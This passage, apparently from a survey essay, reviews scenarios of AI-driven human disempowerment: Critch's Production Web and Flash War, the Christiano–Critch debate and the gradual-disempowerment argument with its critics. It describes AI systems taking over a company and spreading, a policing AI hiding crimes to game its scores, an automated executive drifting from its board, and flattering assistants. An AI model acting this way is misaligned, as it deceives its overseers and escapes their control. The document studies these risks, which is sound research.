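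A year leaves little time for automated factories, investment funds and armies to spread through society as they do in the 2021 story. Patel's summary of the interview includes the possibility that people couldn't control a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Christiano's 2026 scenario begins inside a single company, as he had expected in 2019 if takeoff was fast enough. AI systems take over the company, then spread across the internet and absorb others. Mowshowitz suspects that many people won't believe an incident could grow in this way. He argues that it could if the systems had to keep expanding to protect what they had seized, but an AI that had secured its reward might also not care about controlling anything else.

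## Critch's Production Web and the dispute about its cause

On 31 March 2021, a week before Christiano's second story appeared, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It contains several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. Critch, a former MIRI research fellow and algorithmic stock trader, put much of the blame on competition. Christiano and others replied in the comments that the machines in his stories were simply misaligned. Their long argument is the most direct attempt to settle whether a catastrophe involving many AI systems requires those systems to be misaligned.

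### The Production Web

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into management software that analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and messages, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even resolve conflicts. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry, and some companies replace their chief executives with it.

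The most automated companies make deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities supply a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together these companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One of them develops an engineering assistant, which also improves the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages. In Critch's story, the closed loop of companies forms because automated companies can do business with each other faster than with anybody else, whereas Alexander had thought such a loop could form only by accident.

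People live well at first because the web sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. But the companies switch to digital currencies to avoid waiting for banks, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Low prices also make it hard to take the companies to court, since antitrust policy is mainly concerned with whether consumers are worse off. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone is certain that the companies' goals don't include human survival, people depend on the companies' facilities and can't overcome their defences. The companies no longer need to appease people, and they gradually use up or ruin resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

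### Changing who does what

Critch tells the story four times with different details.

| Version | What companies automate first | How the web escapes human control |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies abandon human-run banks for digital currencies |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate too, and countries with loose rules outgrow strict ones |
| 1d | Bargaining | Software makes deals faster than governments can respond |

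Governments resist more in version 1c. They demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how the spending will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax their rules too or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

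Version 1d takes little more than a year. A fictional company releases bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to build decentralized autonomous organizations, programs that make deals and hold money without a human manager. By day 150, these organizations do business with almost every major company. One of them builds free houses, at a rate of 100,000 a day by the end of the year, so hardly anybody wants to stop it. Then three of the organizations start covering the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day until its resources run out. If the resources lasted, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The three organizations avoid conflict by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors.

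Critch varies which jobs go first, what happens to the banks and how fast everything happens, but he keeps the companies' objectives much the same. In every version, the companies could loosely be described as maximizing production, while their true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that came out of training for productive business practices. The variants illustrate that it may not matter whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. None of them covers the case where the software faithfully serves the companies' owners, which the commenters went on to argue about.

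A later reviewer admired the post but doubted another assumption shared by all the versions, that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. The reviewer thought more work on the stories could probably deal with this.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch called the common element in these stories a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group still gets to the restaurant if different people take turns leading. If you wanted to keep one person away from the restaurant, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade that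 person to leave the group. Critch thought that with AI, too, changing how companies compete might be easier than correcting or shutting down a particular company.

Critch expected to find a control loop behind any robust process. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold, whatever the cause. In the Production Web, competitive pressure has this role. A company that keeps slow human managers loses business to faster companies, so the economy keeps automating no matter which company hesitates. It is therefore possible to predict that machines will replace people without predicting who will install them. Critch warned against treating such processes as agents with wishes of their own, and he didn't think they were all bad. He favoured a proposal for competing suppliers of regulation to keep up with new technology.

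The idea of a control loop adds to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of structural risk by explaining why reforming one company might do little to reduce the danger. Competitors would take over whatever that company gave up. Critch thought Zwetsloot and Dafoe had a fairly similar outlook to his own but had paid little attention to the loops that keep a bad structure in place.

Critch offered two compatible explanations for how the Production Web story ends. In one, numerous agents destroy humanity together, each playing a significant part. In the other, pressure to produce more gradually excludes people from control and then from existence. He compared the two to chemical and biological descriptions of the same body. The first explanation suggests giving every agent a strong preference against marginalizing humanity, and the second suggests reducing the pressure and finding more cooperative ways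 to do business. Critch thought both remedies were valuable and arguably necessary. But the explanations can be compatible even if only one remedy is needed. If the first remedy would work alone, competition is dangerous only because the agents are defective.

### Flash War

Critch's other example relies much less on AI. Two countries build systems to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers have public orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch accepted that this was partly an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But the policy of answering threats with threats turns a false reading into extinction. The example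 is a cleaner case of structural failure than the Production Web because it doesn't require any person or system to have the wrong goals. It is also less informative about AI, since officers who trusted a faulty radar could start the same war.

### Whether the companies fail their own shareholders

Vanessa Kosoy thought the failures in the post happened because the AI systems were misaligned in the usual sense, meaning that the management assistants and autonomous organizations did not pursue the goals of their users and owners. She agreed that systems loyal to different people might get into a tragedy of the commons, in which each one's sensible choices leave all of them worse off, but she didn't see that happening in the stories. Critch asked for a decision that showed a system to be badly misaligned, and offered to explain how a highly aligned system could have made it.

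Christiano agreed that competition would make companies produce and invest a great deal. He thought an aligned company would automate too, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as the others. But he argued that competition doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds, and that an aligned company would use them for its shareholders. He asked why it would care about production for its own sake if none of its owners did, and why the automated chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to a worried board. He also asked why, when food and oxygen ran short, the machines would still manage to get electricity and new factories but not put the same effort into keeping their owners alive.

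This last question is the hardest for Critch. A company that is trying to serve its shareholders can still disappoint them in many subtle ways, but it is harder to explain why it would suffocate them, since that harm would be obvious.

One commenter doubted that companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now, arguing that they try to raise their share price instead. A company might do this by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, or by ruining a rival whose shares she also owns. These are good examples, but they support Christiano's view as much as Critch's. The share price is a proxy for what the shareholder wants, and a system that raises it while harming her has the same fault as Christiano's policing system.

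### A board that stops checking

Critch replied with a more detailed account of how a company might go wrong. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. Then the board realizes that these check-ins slow the company down, and tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. The board tells it to go ahead anyway, because other boards are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make that harder.

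In this account, the chief executive follows its instructions and tells the truth about the cost. Critch blamed the boards' failure to bargain with each other, and admitted that he should have written "bargaining failure" more often in the original stories.

Christiano considered Critch's chief executive a paradigm case of misalignment, and the sort of system one would get by making no progress on alignment. It keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants. He argued that if a system does good things only when somebody can check, and knows that its other actions will lead to that person's death, then it isn't trying to help them, even if checking would slow it down.

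A lack of information doesn't explain the ending of Critch's story. When the meetings stop, the chief executive might make honest mistakes about what the board would like, and Christiano's definition of intent alignment allows for that. But it would still know that the board members want to keep breathing. To explain the ending, Critch needs a chief executive that knows what is happening and can't prevent it alone. This is possible, because one company that stopped polluting would lose business, and its competitors would go on destroying the atmosphere.

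But then the chief executives have a strong reason to negotiate. A commenter asked why several of them, reasoning the same way, wouldn't take the problem to their boards, propose a way to coordinate and start brokering an agreement. Kosoy similarly argued in her reply to Critch that if people had aligned systems, they could ask those systems to work out how to cooperate.

Critch answered that an aligned system isn't necessarily good at bargaining, and Christiano agreed. Critch also thought companies would find it easier to agree on something simple, such as producing more, than on something as complex as safeguarding human values. This may be true of most human values, but it is much less convincing for breathable air, which is easy to define and measure. The organizations in version 1d are also good enough at negotiating to divide up the whole planet.

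Another commenter thought the disagreement might be about how difficult the check-ins are. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system starts off only slightly misaligned, and competition is largely to blame when the board stops doing them. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description seems more accurate. The commenter guessed that Critch expected check-ins to stay fairly easy but become uncompetitive, and that Christiano expected them to get much harder as the systems improved, as they do in his 2021 story.

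In the comments on that story, Critch asked whether the "alignment failure" in its title was a failure of the whole ecosystem or of each machine. Christiano said it was a failure of every machine. He said the story was "not a story where some machines were trying to help humans" and their interactions got in the way. He thought intent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web, though it wouldn't prevent some other existential risks from AI.

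### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch objected to Christiano's sorting of systems into aligned and misaligned. He thought of alignment as a matter of degree, and said it was unsafe to treat numbers very close to 1 as exactly 1. For example, 0.9999 to the power of one million is about 4 × 10^-44, while 1 to the same power is still 1.

Whether to multiply the probabilities depends on what the 0.9999 measures. Suppose it is the chance that a system never does anything disastrous, and that a million systems fail independently. If any one failure is enough to destroy society, the chance of survival is about 4 × 10^-44. But on average only 100 systems would fail, and a society that could cope with a few hundred rogue systems would almost certainly survive. The systems also might not be independent. If they were identical copies that either all failed or all worked, the chance of no failures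 would be 0.9999, but there would be a one in 10,000 chance that all million failed, which would be much worse.

Multiplying makes more sense when errors accumulate. Suppose each decision by the automated chief executive preserves 99.99 per cent of the match between what the company does and what the board wants. About 90 per cent of the match is left after 1,000 decisions, but only about 0.005 per cent after 100,000. If the board restored the full match after every 1,000 decisions, it would never fall much below 90 per cent. This calculation fits Critch's story well, because abandoning the check-ins ruins the company. But Critch didn't propose it, and used his figures only to warn against rounding up.

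It also assumes that the chief executive never corrects itself. Critch considered the possibility that a system close enough to perfect alignment would correct the rest by itself, but he doubted that very many systems would be close enough. Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the systems in the story would be very poorly aligned, because they knew they could do something much better for the people they worked for and didn't care.

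A commenter suggested a better example of slight misalignment causing great harm. Two AI systems each give 90 per cent weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources, and they compete so ruthlessly that the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The commenter gave no other figures, but suppose that each time one system grabs resources, human welfare falls by 1 point and the system takes 10 points of resources from the other. A system that grabs alone loses 0.9 points for the harm to people and gains 1 point for the resources, a net gain of 0.1. If the other system is grabbing, it loses 1.9 points by holding back and 1.8 by joining in. Each system therefore does better by grabbing, whatever the other does, and both end up 1.8 points worse off by their own standards than if neither had grabbed.

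Neither system would grab anything if it cared only about human welfare, so the disaster depends on both the small defect and the competition. But suppose the 10 per cent isn't a defect, and each system faithfully serves an owner who cares a little about having more than the other owner. The calculation is the same, but now neither system is misaligned in Christiano's sense. This is probably the strongest case for a structural failure among aligned systems, though it relies on the owners being unable to make a deal. The commenter thought very capable systems would be unlikely to fail at bargaining in such obvious ways, and that systems that bargained badly would also acquire fewer resources.

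### How quickly the greedy win

Critch said human values might also lose out because companies and other groups with no plan except to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that want something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano accepted that this would happen, but thought it would happen very slowly. He said that if someone saved 95 per cent when the average saving rate was 99 per cent, their share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

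Christiano showed no working, and a simple calculation gives a smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, your wealth grows by a factor of 10^(4 × 95/99), or about 6,900, while the economy grows by a factor of 10^4. Your share falls by about 31 per cent. The result is closer to Christiano's figure if people instead save a fraction of their whole wealth every time the economy doubles. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings, and your share is multiplied by 95/99 each time, so you lose about 42 per cent of it.

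Christiano's conclusion holds either way. You become thousands of times richer, and your share shrinks slowly enough that nobody drives you out. But this depends on a high saving rate, and Christiano put the world's current rate at only 25 per cent. By the first method, people who kept to that rate while everyone else saved 99 per cent would get about ten times richer as the economy grew 10,000-fold, and they would lose 99.9 per cent of their share. He expected that keeping people safe and comfortable would take a small part of such a large economy, so people who started with a reasonable amount could afford to save nearly everything else. He also pointed out that taxes and wars move far more wealth than small differences in saving do.

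The assumption of equal returns is the more serious problem. Critch's boards gave up their check-ins because these slowed them down, and such delays reduce a company's growth rather than its saving. If staying answerable to people made a company's growth rate a fifth lower, it would grow by a factor of about 1,600 while its rivals grew by 10,000, leaving it 84 per cent smaller relative to them. Christiano's calculation therefore shows that people can afford to spend money on themselves, but not that they can supervise their machines without falling behind. He allowed for this by saying that the pressures Critch described were too weak to matter unless aligning a single system with a single user or organization turned out to be hard.

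Critch thought there would be other harms. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within the first begins to care more about efficient business than about people, and the group's fully automated companies help the first culture pull ahead. The second culture copies them to keep up. The AI systems do what the group in the first culture wants, so the misaligned party is that group of people.

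Christiano asked why that group should grow faster than people who cared about human flourishing and still invested most of their money. Critch thought part of the answer might be Wei Dai's idea that groups with uniform values coordinate more easily. Christiano didn't see how this applied to competing firms, because an American widget maker that gave its methods to a Chinese one for free would lose money and be less likely to survive than a firm that charged for them. He kept asking for a concrete example of the production-maximizing parts of two societies cooperating better than the societies themselves. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and then said he would try to clear up the confusion in a new post.

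### Whether honest advisers would prevent it

Carl Shulman considered how governments would respond. He put the American economy at over $20 trillion, or over $40 trillion with NATO allies and Japan, and China's at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. On these figures, the two blocs produce about 40 per cent of the world's output, and Shulman thought computing and AI were even more concentrated. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned at least well enough not to lie about an approaching extermination, the advisers would tell leaders that they were going to die along with everyone else.

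Shulman thought there were few enough of these powers to make a bargain feasible, and that they were rich enough to pay for safety and stay ahead of everyone else. He expected them to handle AI as they have handled nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, rather than as they have handled climate change. A bargain could fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. Otherwise, he thought reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove most of the risk. In his view, competition mattered mainly because it would lead people to give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

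This reply is strong against the Production Web as Critch wrote it, because an adviser could easily describe suffocation and no leader would want it. It would be weaker against a story in which people slowly lost influence but stayed alive and comfortable.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was, and gave his own odds. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology, in a race to the bottom that ended in involuntary human extinction. He put the chance of a single power or system taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. Both estimates were well below those he would have given three years earlier, partly because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the harms of their work and governments were pressing to regulate it.

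Shulman answered that the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. He also thought it quite possible that a robot rebellion would include software from more than one company or country. So Critch's odds don't really bear on his disagreement with Christiano, because they compare a catastrophe involving many powers with one involving a single power, and the systems could be misaligned in both.

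Another commenter tried to construct a scenario in which mostly aligned AI systems go to war. Leaders hand military decisions to systems they wrongly believe are extremely competent. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats like those in Flash War, explain them openly, and sincerely believe the threats won't lead to catastrophe. Then something triggers the threats, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene. At every step, both the people and the systems think they are doing what is best for their own side.

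Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected AI powerful enough to be put in charge of nuclear weapons to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system outperform people in many other areas and assume it was just as good at this one. The commenter added that competition could make leaders so eager to hand over decisions that they wouldn't properly check whether it was.

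The commenter's story meets Christiano's definition better than anything in the original post, because its systems are incompetent but not disloyal. Shulman objects only that the story is unlikely. It does require AI that is good enough for leaders to trust it with a war but bad at predicting whether its own threats will start one, which is an odd combination. But people have trusted their own military advisers too much in the same way, and the commenter mentioned overconfident military bureaucracies as a precedent.

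### Two failures in one story

Critch and Christiano were closer to agreement by the end of the discussion. Critch said the problem was "failing to cooperate on alignment", not cooperation itself, and that people could solve it only by being good at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano said they seemed to broadly agree on that, though they still disagreed about which kind of work was more useful.

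Critch had also added an example by Katja Grace to his post after a reader suggested it. In it, a businessman called Bob uses AI to plan his strategy. Bob gets a great business, but the AI system's strange values determine the future. Critch presented this as a short-sighted use of aligned systems, but in the passage he quoted, Grace wrote that the outcome required both that Bob misuse the AI and that the AI be misaligned.

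Rohin Shah reached a similar view when he summarized the longer stories for a newsletter. He found the Production Web and Christiano's 2021 story quite alike, although Critch presented his mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano his as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought that each story needed both failures, and that neither story would be very plausible if people eliminated one of the failures or made it much less severe. Critch said he agreed, which makes it hard to read the Production Web as a disaster that would happen even if every company's AI were well aligned.

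## Gradual disempowerment without misaligned systems

In January 2025 six researchers argued that humanity could lose control even if every AI system obeyed its user. One of them, Jan Kulveit, had commented on Christiano's story in 2019. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), starts with why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but these systems also can't run without people. A factory has to offer wages that workers will accept. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Ideas spread through human minds, so a belief that makes its followers starve tends to disappear with them.

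AI that can do the work and the thinking removes the need for people. Alexander had made the same argument about one coffee plantation, and Kulveit and colleagues extend it to a whole civilization. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence this way without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

### How a government stops needing its citizens

Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars a year (the figures are invented), with 80 billion from taxes on wages and workers' spending and 20 billion from taxes on companies. If a tenth of the workers emigrate, it loses 8 billion. If a tenth of the companies' business moves abroad, it loses 2 billion. Then AI takes over most of the work, and the government gets 10 billion from workers and 90 billion from companies that run AI. It now loses 1 billion if a tenth of the workers leave and 9 billion if a tenth of the companies' business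 does. A finance minister who cares about citizens as much as before can now have a financial reason to build power stations before schools.

Governments need more from people than taxes. "Gradual Disempowerment" points out that a human bureaucracy can do only what people can think of and are willing to carry out. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an army of obedient machines wouldn't. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their growing income on lobbying and on persuading the public that rapid automation is sensible. The government relaxes its rules, AI takes over more work, and an even larger share of the government's revenue comes from AI.

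A rentier state is a country that lives on something other than its people's work, usually oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies this idea to AI, using Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. A government that doesn't need its people's work may still pay them well, though they have little power to insist on it. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of revenue doesn't alone determine how it treats people. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and a fully automated state might not.

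The remedy proposed there is a tax on the use of AI models, which governments should adopt before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. The money could support people who lose their jobs, but the tax would also make the government depend on AI for revenue, which is what weakens that incentive in the first place. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, suggests a way to reduce this problem. The state could give everyone some of the tax revenue, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. People would then have their own incomes without needing a new government decision in their favour every year, though they would still need the state to respect their property.

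### Which part is misaligned

The policing system in Christiano's story hides crimes to improve its scores. In a gradual disempowerment version, it does exactly what the city government tells it to do. The city now depends on taxes from a data centre, so the government tells the system to guard the data centre and not the poorer districts. The city government has become misaligned, but an auditor would find nothing wrong with the software.

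Clarke had already discussed lobbying and dependency, and had wondered whether Part I could happen even if intent alignment were solved. Kulveit and colleagues tried to show that something like it could. Kulveit later complained, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025), that readers kept treating the argument as a retelling of Christiano's story about influence-seeking. Those readers were mistaken, since obedient systems don't seek influence for themselves.

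If every AI obeys its user, it matters who the user is. Kulveit argues that a powerful company or government will probably build superintelligent AI, after years in which weaker AI has already made people less important to that institution. The AI is unlikely to be your faithful representative, running in your garage. Intent alignment is harder to judge when the user is a ministry, because it isn't obvious what the ministry wants or which official can speak for it.

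Kulveit, replying to Davidson, described two possibilities for an American government run by AI. If the systems serve the government in general, officials will end up approving decisions they don't really make. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, or why systems serving the state wouldn't pursue its official aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit thinks the people nominally in charge of a large institution often serve it more than they direct it. That is true of many chief executives and ministers, but they can usually still refuse a decision that would obviously ruin them.

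### Whether the owners would lose too

Davidson thought the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either required misaligned AI or left some humans with enormous power. He could imagine everyone losing control even if alignment were solved, but guessed that this was ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

His main reason was that humans would own the capital, so they would receive all income if AI systems earned no wages. If the systems did earn wages, competition might push these down to the cost of running them, since anyone could make more copies, and a government could tax more than half of what remained. AI could invest people's money for them. People with money would also decide which films, friends and ideas AI companies supplied, because the companies would need buyers.

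Kulveit answered that owning things is safer when you can also work. Property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people without wages rely on it more. One of his co-authors said that someone whose savings are stolen won't starve if they have a job, but a pensioner whose pension is stolen might. The co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another reader replied that the same rules would restrict AI systems at least as much. Davidson concluded that this favoured the people who were allowed to invest, which is again a case of some humans gaining at the expense of others.

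Kulveit objected that economists take people's preferences as given, although culture largely creates them. He thought anonymous social media accounts had influenced Elon Musk's opinions, even though Musk had over ten million times as much money as the people running them. Wealth may therefore not protect people from being influenced. Davidson pointed out that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture, but this helps less than it seems to, because a company that controls a popular source of clickbait still has a reason to keep producing it.

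Kulveit used the British tax office, HM Revenue and Customs, as an example of formal power becoming empty. Centuries ago the monarch had a lot of control over customs duties and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides much about them. A commenter replied that the monarchy hadn't lost this power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing what happened to others. The example shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that went with it, but it gives little support to the idea that rulers would lose their power without noticing.

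Obedient AI could be enough to cause most people the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if a few hundred owners and officials stayed in charge. The claim that those owners and officials would lose control too is harder to defend, and critics press for a concrete story of how that would happen.

### What aligned advisers could prevent

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the argument, proposed that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, was exactly what this problem needed. Ryan Greenblatt made a similar objection at more length. If AI systems can easily be aligned with individuals, people can ask them how a new way of governing a company or country would affect their own power. Shareholders who learn that they are about to lose control will vote against the change. Greenblatt didn't think everyone had to cooperate,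 because each person's selfish wish to keep power would be enough to leave some humans with most of it. He still thought that biological weapons might cause mass deaths and that the distribution of power might be very bad.

He also thought people would be cheap to keep alive, since feeding everybody costs about 1 per cent of the world's output. A critic answered that living as comfortably as people do today costs closer to 100 per cent. But if output grew a hundredfold, today's standard of living would also cost about 1 per cent.

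One reply was that asking for advice is too slow, because when AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for humans to think will lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt answered that people could let aligned AI make the decisions, and that what matters is who gets to spend the profits. This answer is close to what Christiano had told Critch about automated companies, and it works as long as the AI is well aligned and stays that way.

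Making sure of that may itself take time. Greenblatt described a race in which company A is happy for its AI systems to inherit its power, and company B wants its people to keep theirs. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, so it has an even chance of winning. If it spends an extra month on safety, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which lowers its chance to one in three. If the safety work then succeeds half the time, B's people end up in control one time in six. Greenblatt regarded this as a failure to align AI, and as a loss that B takes only once. A recurring loss would be much worse, because losing a third of your influence once leaves you with two thirds, while losing a third of what remains in each of ten rounds leaves you with less than 2 per cent. He thought his disagreement with the paper came down partly to whether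 a single loss or a recurring one is more realistic.

Good advisers also might not be able to stop an arms race. One author confirmed that their claim was meant to cover people with fully aligned personal representatives, though he wasn't certain of it. He imagined several local governments in an arms race, each with a superhuman diplomat, and asked whether the diplomats could end it. He considered it an open empirical question whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent together.

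Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, doubted that people would ask their advisers the right questions. He used the term "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" for the idea that an AI that satisfies foolish preferences doesn't make them wise. Suppose half the officials in a health agency ask their AI how to avoid banning useful tests early in a pandemic, while the other half ask how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment. The tests may stay banned even though every AI helped its user. Byrnes argued that Christiano had been too quick to treat people ending up dead as proof that their AI was misaligned. People can strongly want both to avoid causing trouble now and to be alive later, and an AI may be unable to satisfy both wishes.

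This argument defends the 2025 claim better than the one about speed, because it describes a failure that would persist even if AI systems served people faithfully. But it becomes less plausible as the danger becomes more obvious. An official may prefer not to hear about a slow decline in the public's influence, but would find it harder to ignore advice that the government was about to lose control of its army.

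A co-author replying to Davidson suggested that some leaders would proceed despite the advice. They might accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting their AI do as it pleased with their domain. Others would then have to accept similar deals to keep up. Davidson thought this story still involved misalignment, since a leader could hand over to an AI that represented the leader's interests. The co-author disagreed, but then said his "true objection" was that safe AI would probably perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition would stop people from using it. In that case, many of the systems in use would be misaligned even though somebody knew how to align them. This is a serious worry about competition, but it is inconsistent with the claim that every AI obeys.

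Davidson tried to build the strongest version of this scenario himself. In his story, AI companies could make truthful systems but stop offering them, because their output includes unwelcome statements about the companies and because customers and governments prefer flattery. The companies avoid admitting this, and eventually their own managers have no honest adviser either. The few people who still want the truth control less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and everybody else takes their warnings as an insult. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, that habit might carry over to other subjects, and employees could use truthful models internally. OpenAI released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, which makes the first step of his story easy to believe, although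 the company withdrew that version within days.

### Whether the three systems would drag each other down

Kulveit's essay describes a pattern he calls a shell game. When he says that automation will weaken people economically, listeners reply that the state will redistribute the money. When he says that the state will also need people less, they point to culture and democracy. When he raises culture, they go back to the economy or the state. Each reply is reasonable alone, but AI's ability to replace people weakens all three safeguards at once.

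He also describes a "flinch", in which intelligent people follow the argument and then change the subject to something more familiar. He suspects that careers and funding in AI safety encourage this, but says he doesn't really know what is going on. The flinch may explain why some people ignore the argument, but it isn't a reply to those who have examined the argument and think it fails.

Davidson, for instance, asked why the economy, culture and the state shouldn't keep each other healthy, given that they start out serving people fairly well. Feedback between them can fade out instead of causing a collapse. Suppose people lose 8 points of influence over the economy, and each system passes on half of any loss to the next. Culture loses 4 points, the state loses 2, and the economy then loses 1 more. The losses keep shrinking, and the economy's total loss levels off at about 9 points. If each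 system instead passes on 10 per cent more than it receives, the initial 8-point loss leads to a further loss of nearly 11 points in the economy, and the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs something like the second case, but it is qualitative and doesn't estimate how strongly one system affects another.

Two papers suggest where the effect might be strong, though neither measures it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) gives priority to culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It says that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and weakened trust in institutions, but the work it cites dates from 2014, too early to support much of the claim. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) blames short attention, with governments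 rushing to relieve each visible crisis while nobody deals with the slow decline in people's economic role. In the outcome it describes, elections continue, but representatives approve the recommendations of unelected AI systems.

The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they believe is happening as well as to what is actually happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI is about to make people powerless could cause major political conflict long before AI had that effect. Jedlička calls such a break in society a social singularity.

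Resistance of this kind would weaken the loop, and leaving it out is a real omission. But strikes, mass emigration and mutinies work because somebody needs the people who take part. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the cause, resistance has its best chance early, while governments still need workers and soldiers, which is also when the harm is hardest to see. Davidson saw less reason to work on the problem in advance, because he thought people could watch it develop and respond better later, with help from AI. Kulveit argues against leaving the problem to future AI because the institutions building that AI will have changed by then. He accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most if no AI suddenly takes control first, and he thinks it also makes coups more likely.

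### What anyone could measure

The closest thing to a measurement so far is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines patterns of disempowerment in individual users' conversations with language models, such as a user's values or actions no longer being authentically their own. It links these patterns to the 2025 argument through competition. If teams of people and AI express values that people working alone wouldn't, and still win because they are more efficient, more and more important work will reflect those values. But the paper treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than these patterns, and conversations can't reveal it directly. For example, a citizen might get excellent, honest advice from AI every day and still live under a government that has no reason to listen to them.

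The likelihood of this outcome is also hard to estimate because people define it differently. One commenter on the original argument gave about 40 per cent to something like gradual disempowerment, but included extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, which Davidson counts separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of permanent disempowerment, in which surviving people lose meaningful influence over civilization and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to either. The paper puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but there is no standard way to measure it, and the scale doesn't show how influence is divided among people. A score of 0.3 could describe a country where everyone has a little influence or one where a few owners have all the human influence.

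## Why the research agendas centred on one overseer

AI safety researchers knew the stories about many systems and took them seriously. In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 people working on AI safety or governance, and 75 answered. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. On average they gave 16 per cent to a takeover by a single superintelligence, 18 per cent to Part I of Christiano's 2019 story and 16 per cent to Part II. War and deliberate misuse together got 26 per cent, and other scenarios got the rest.

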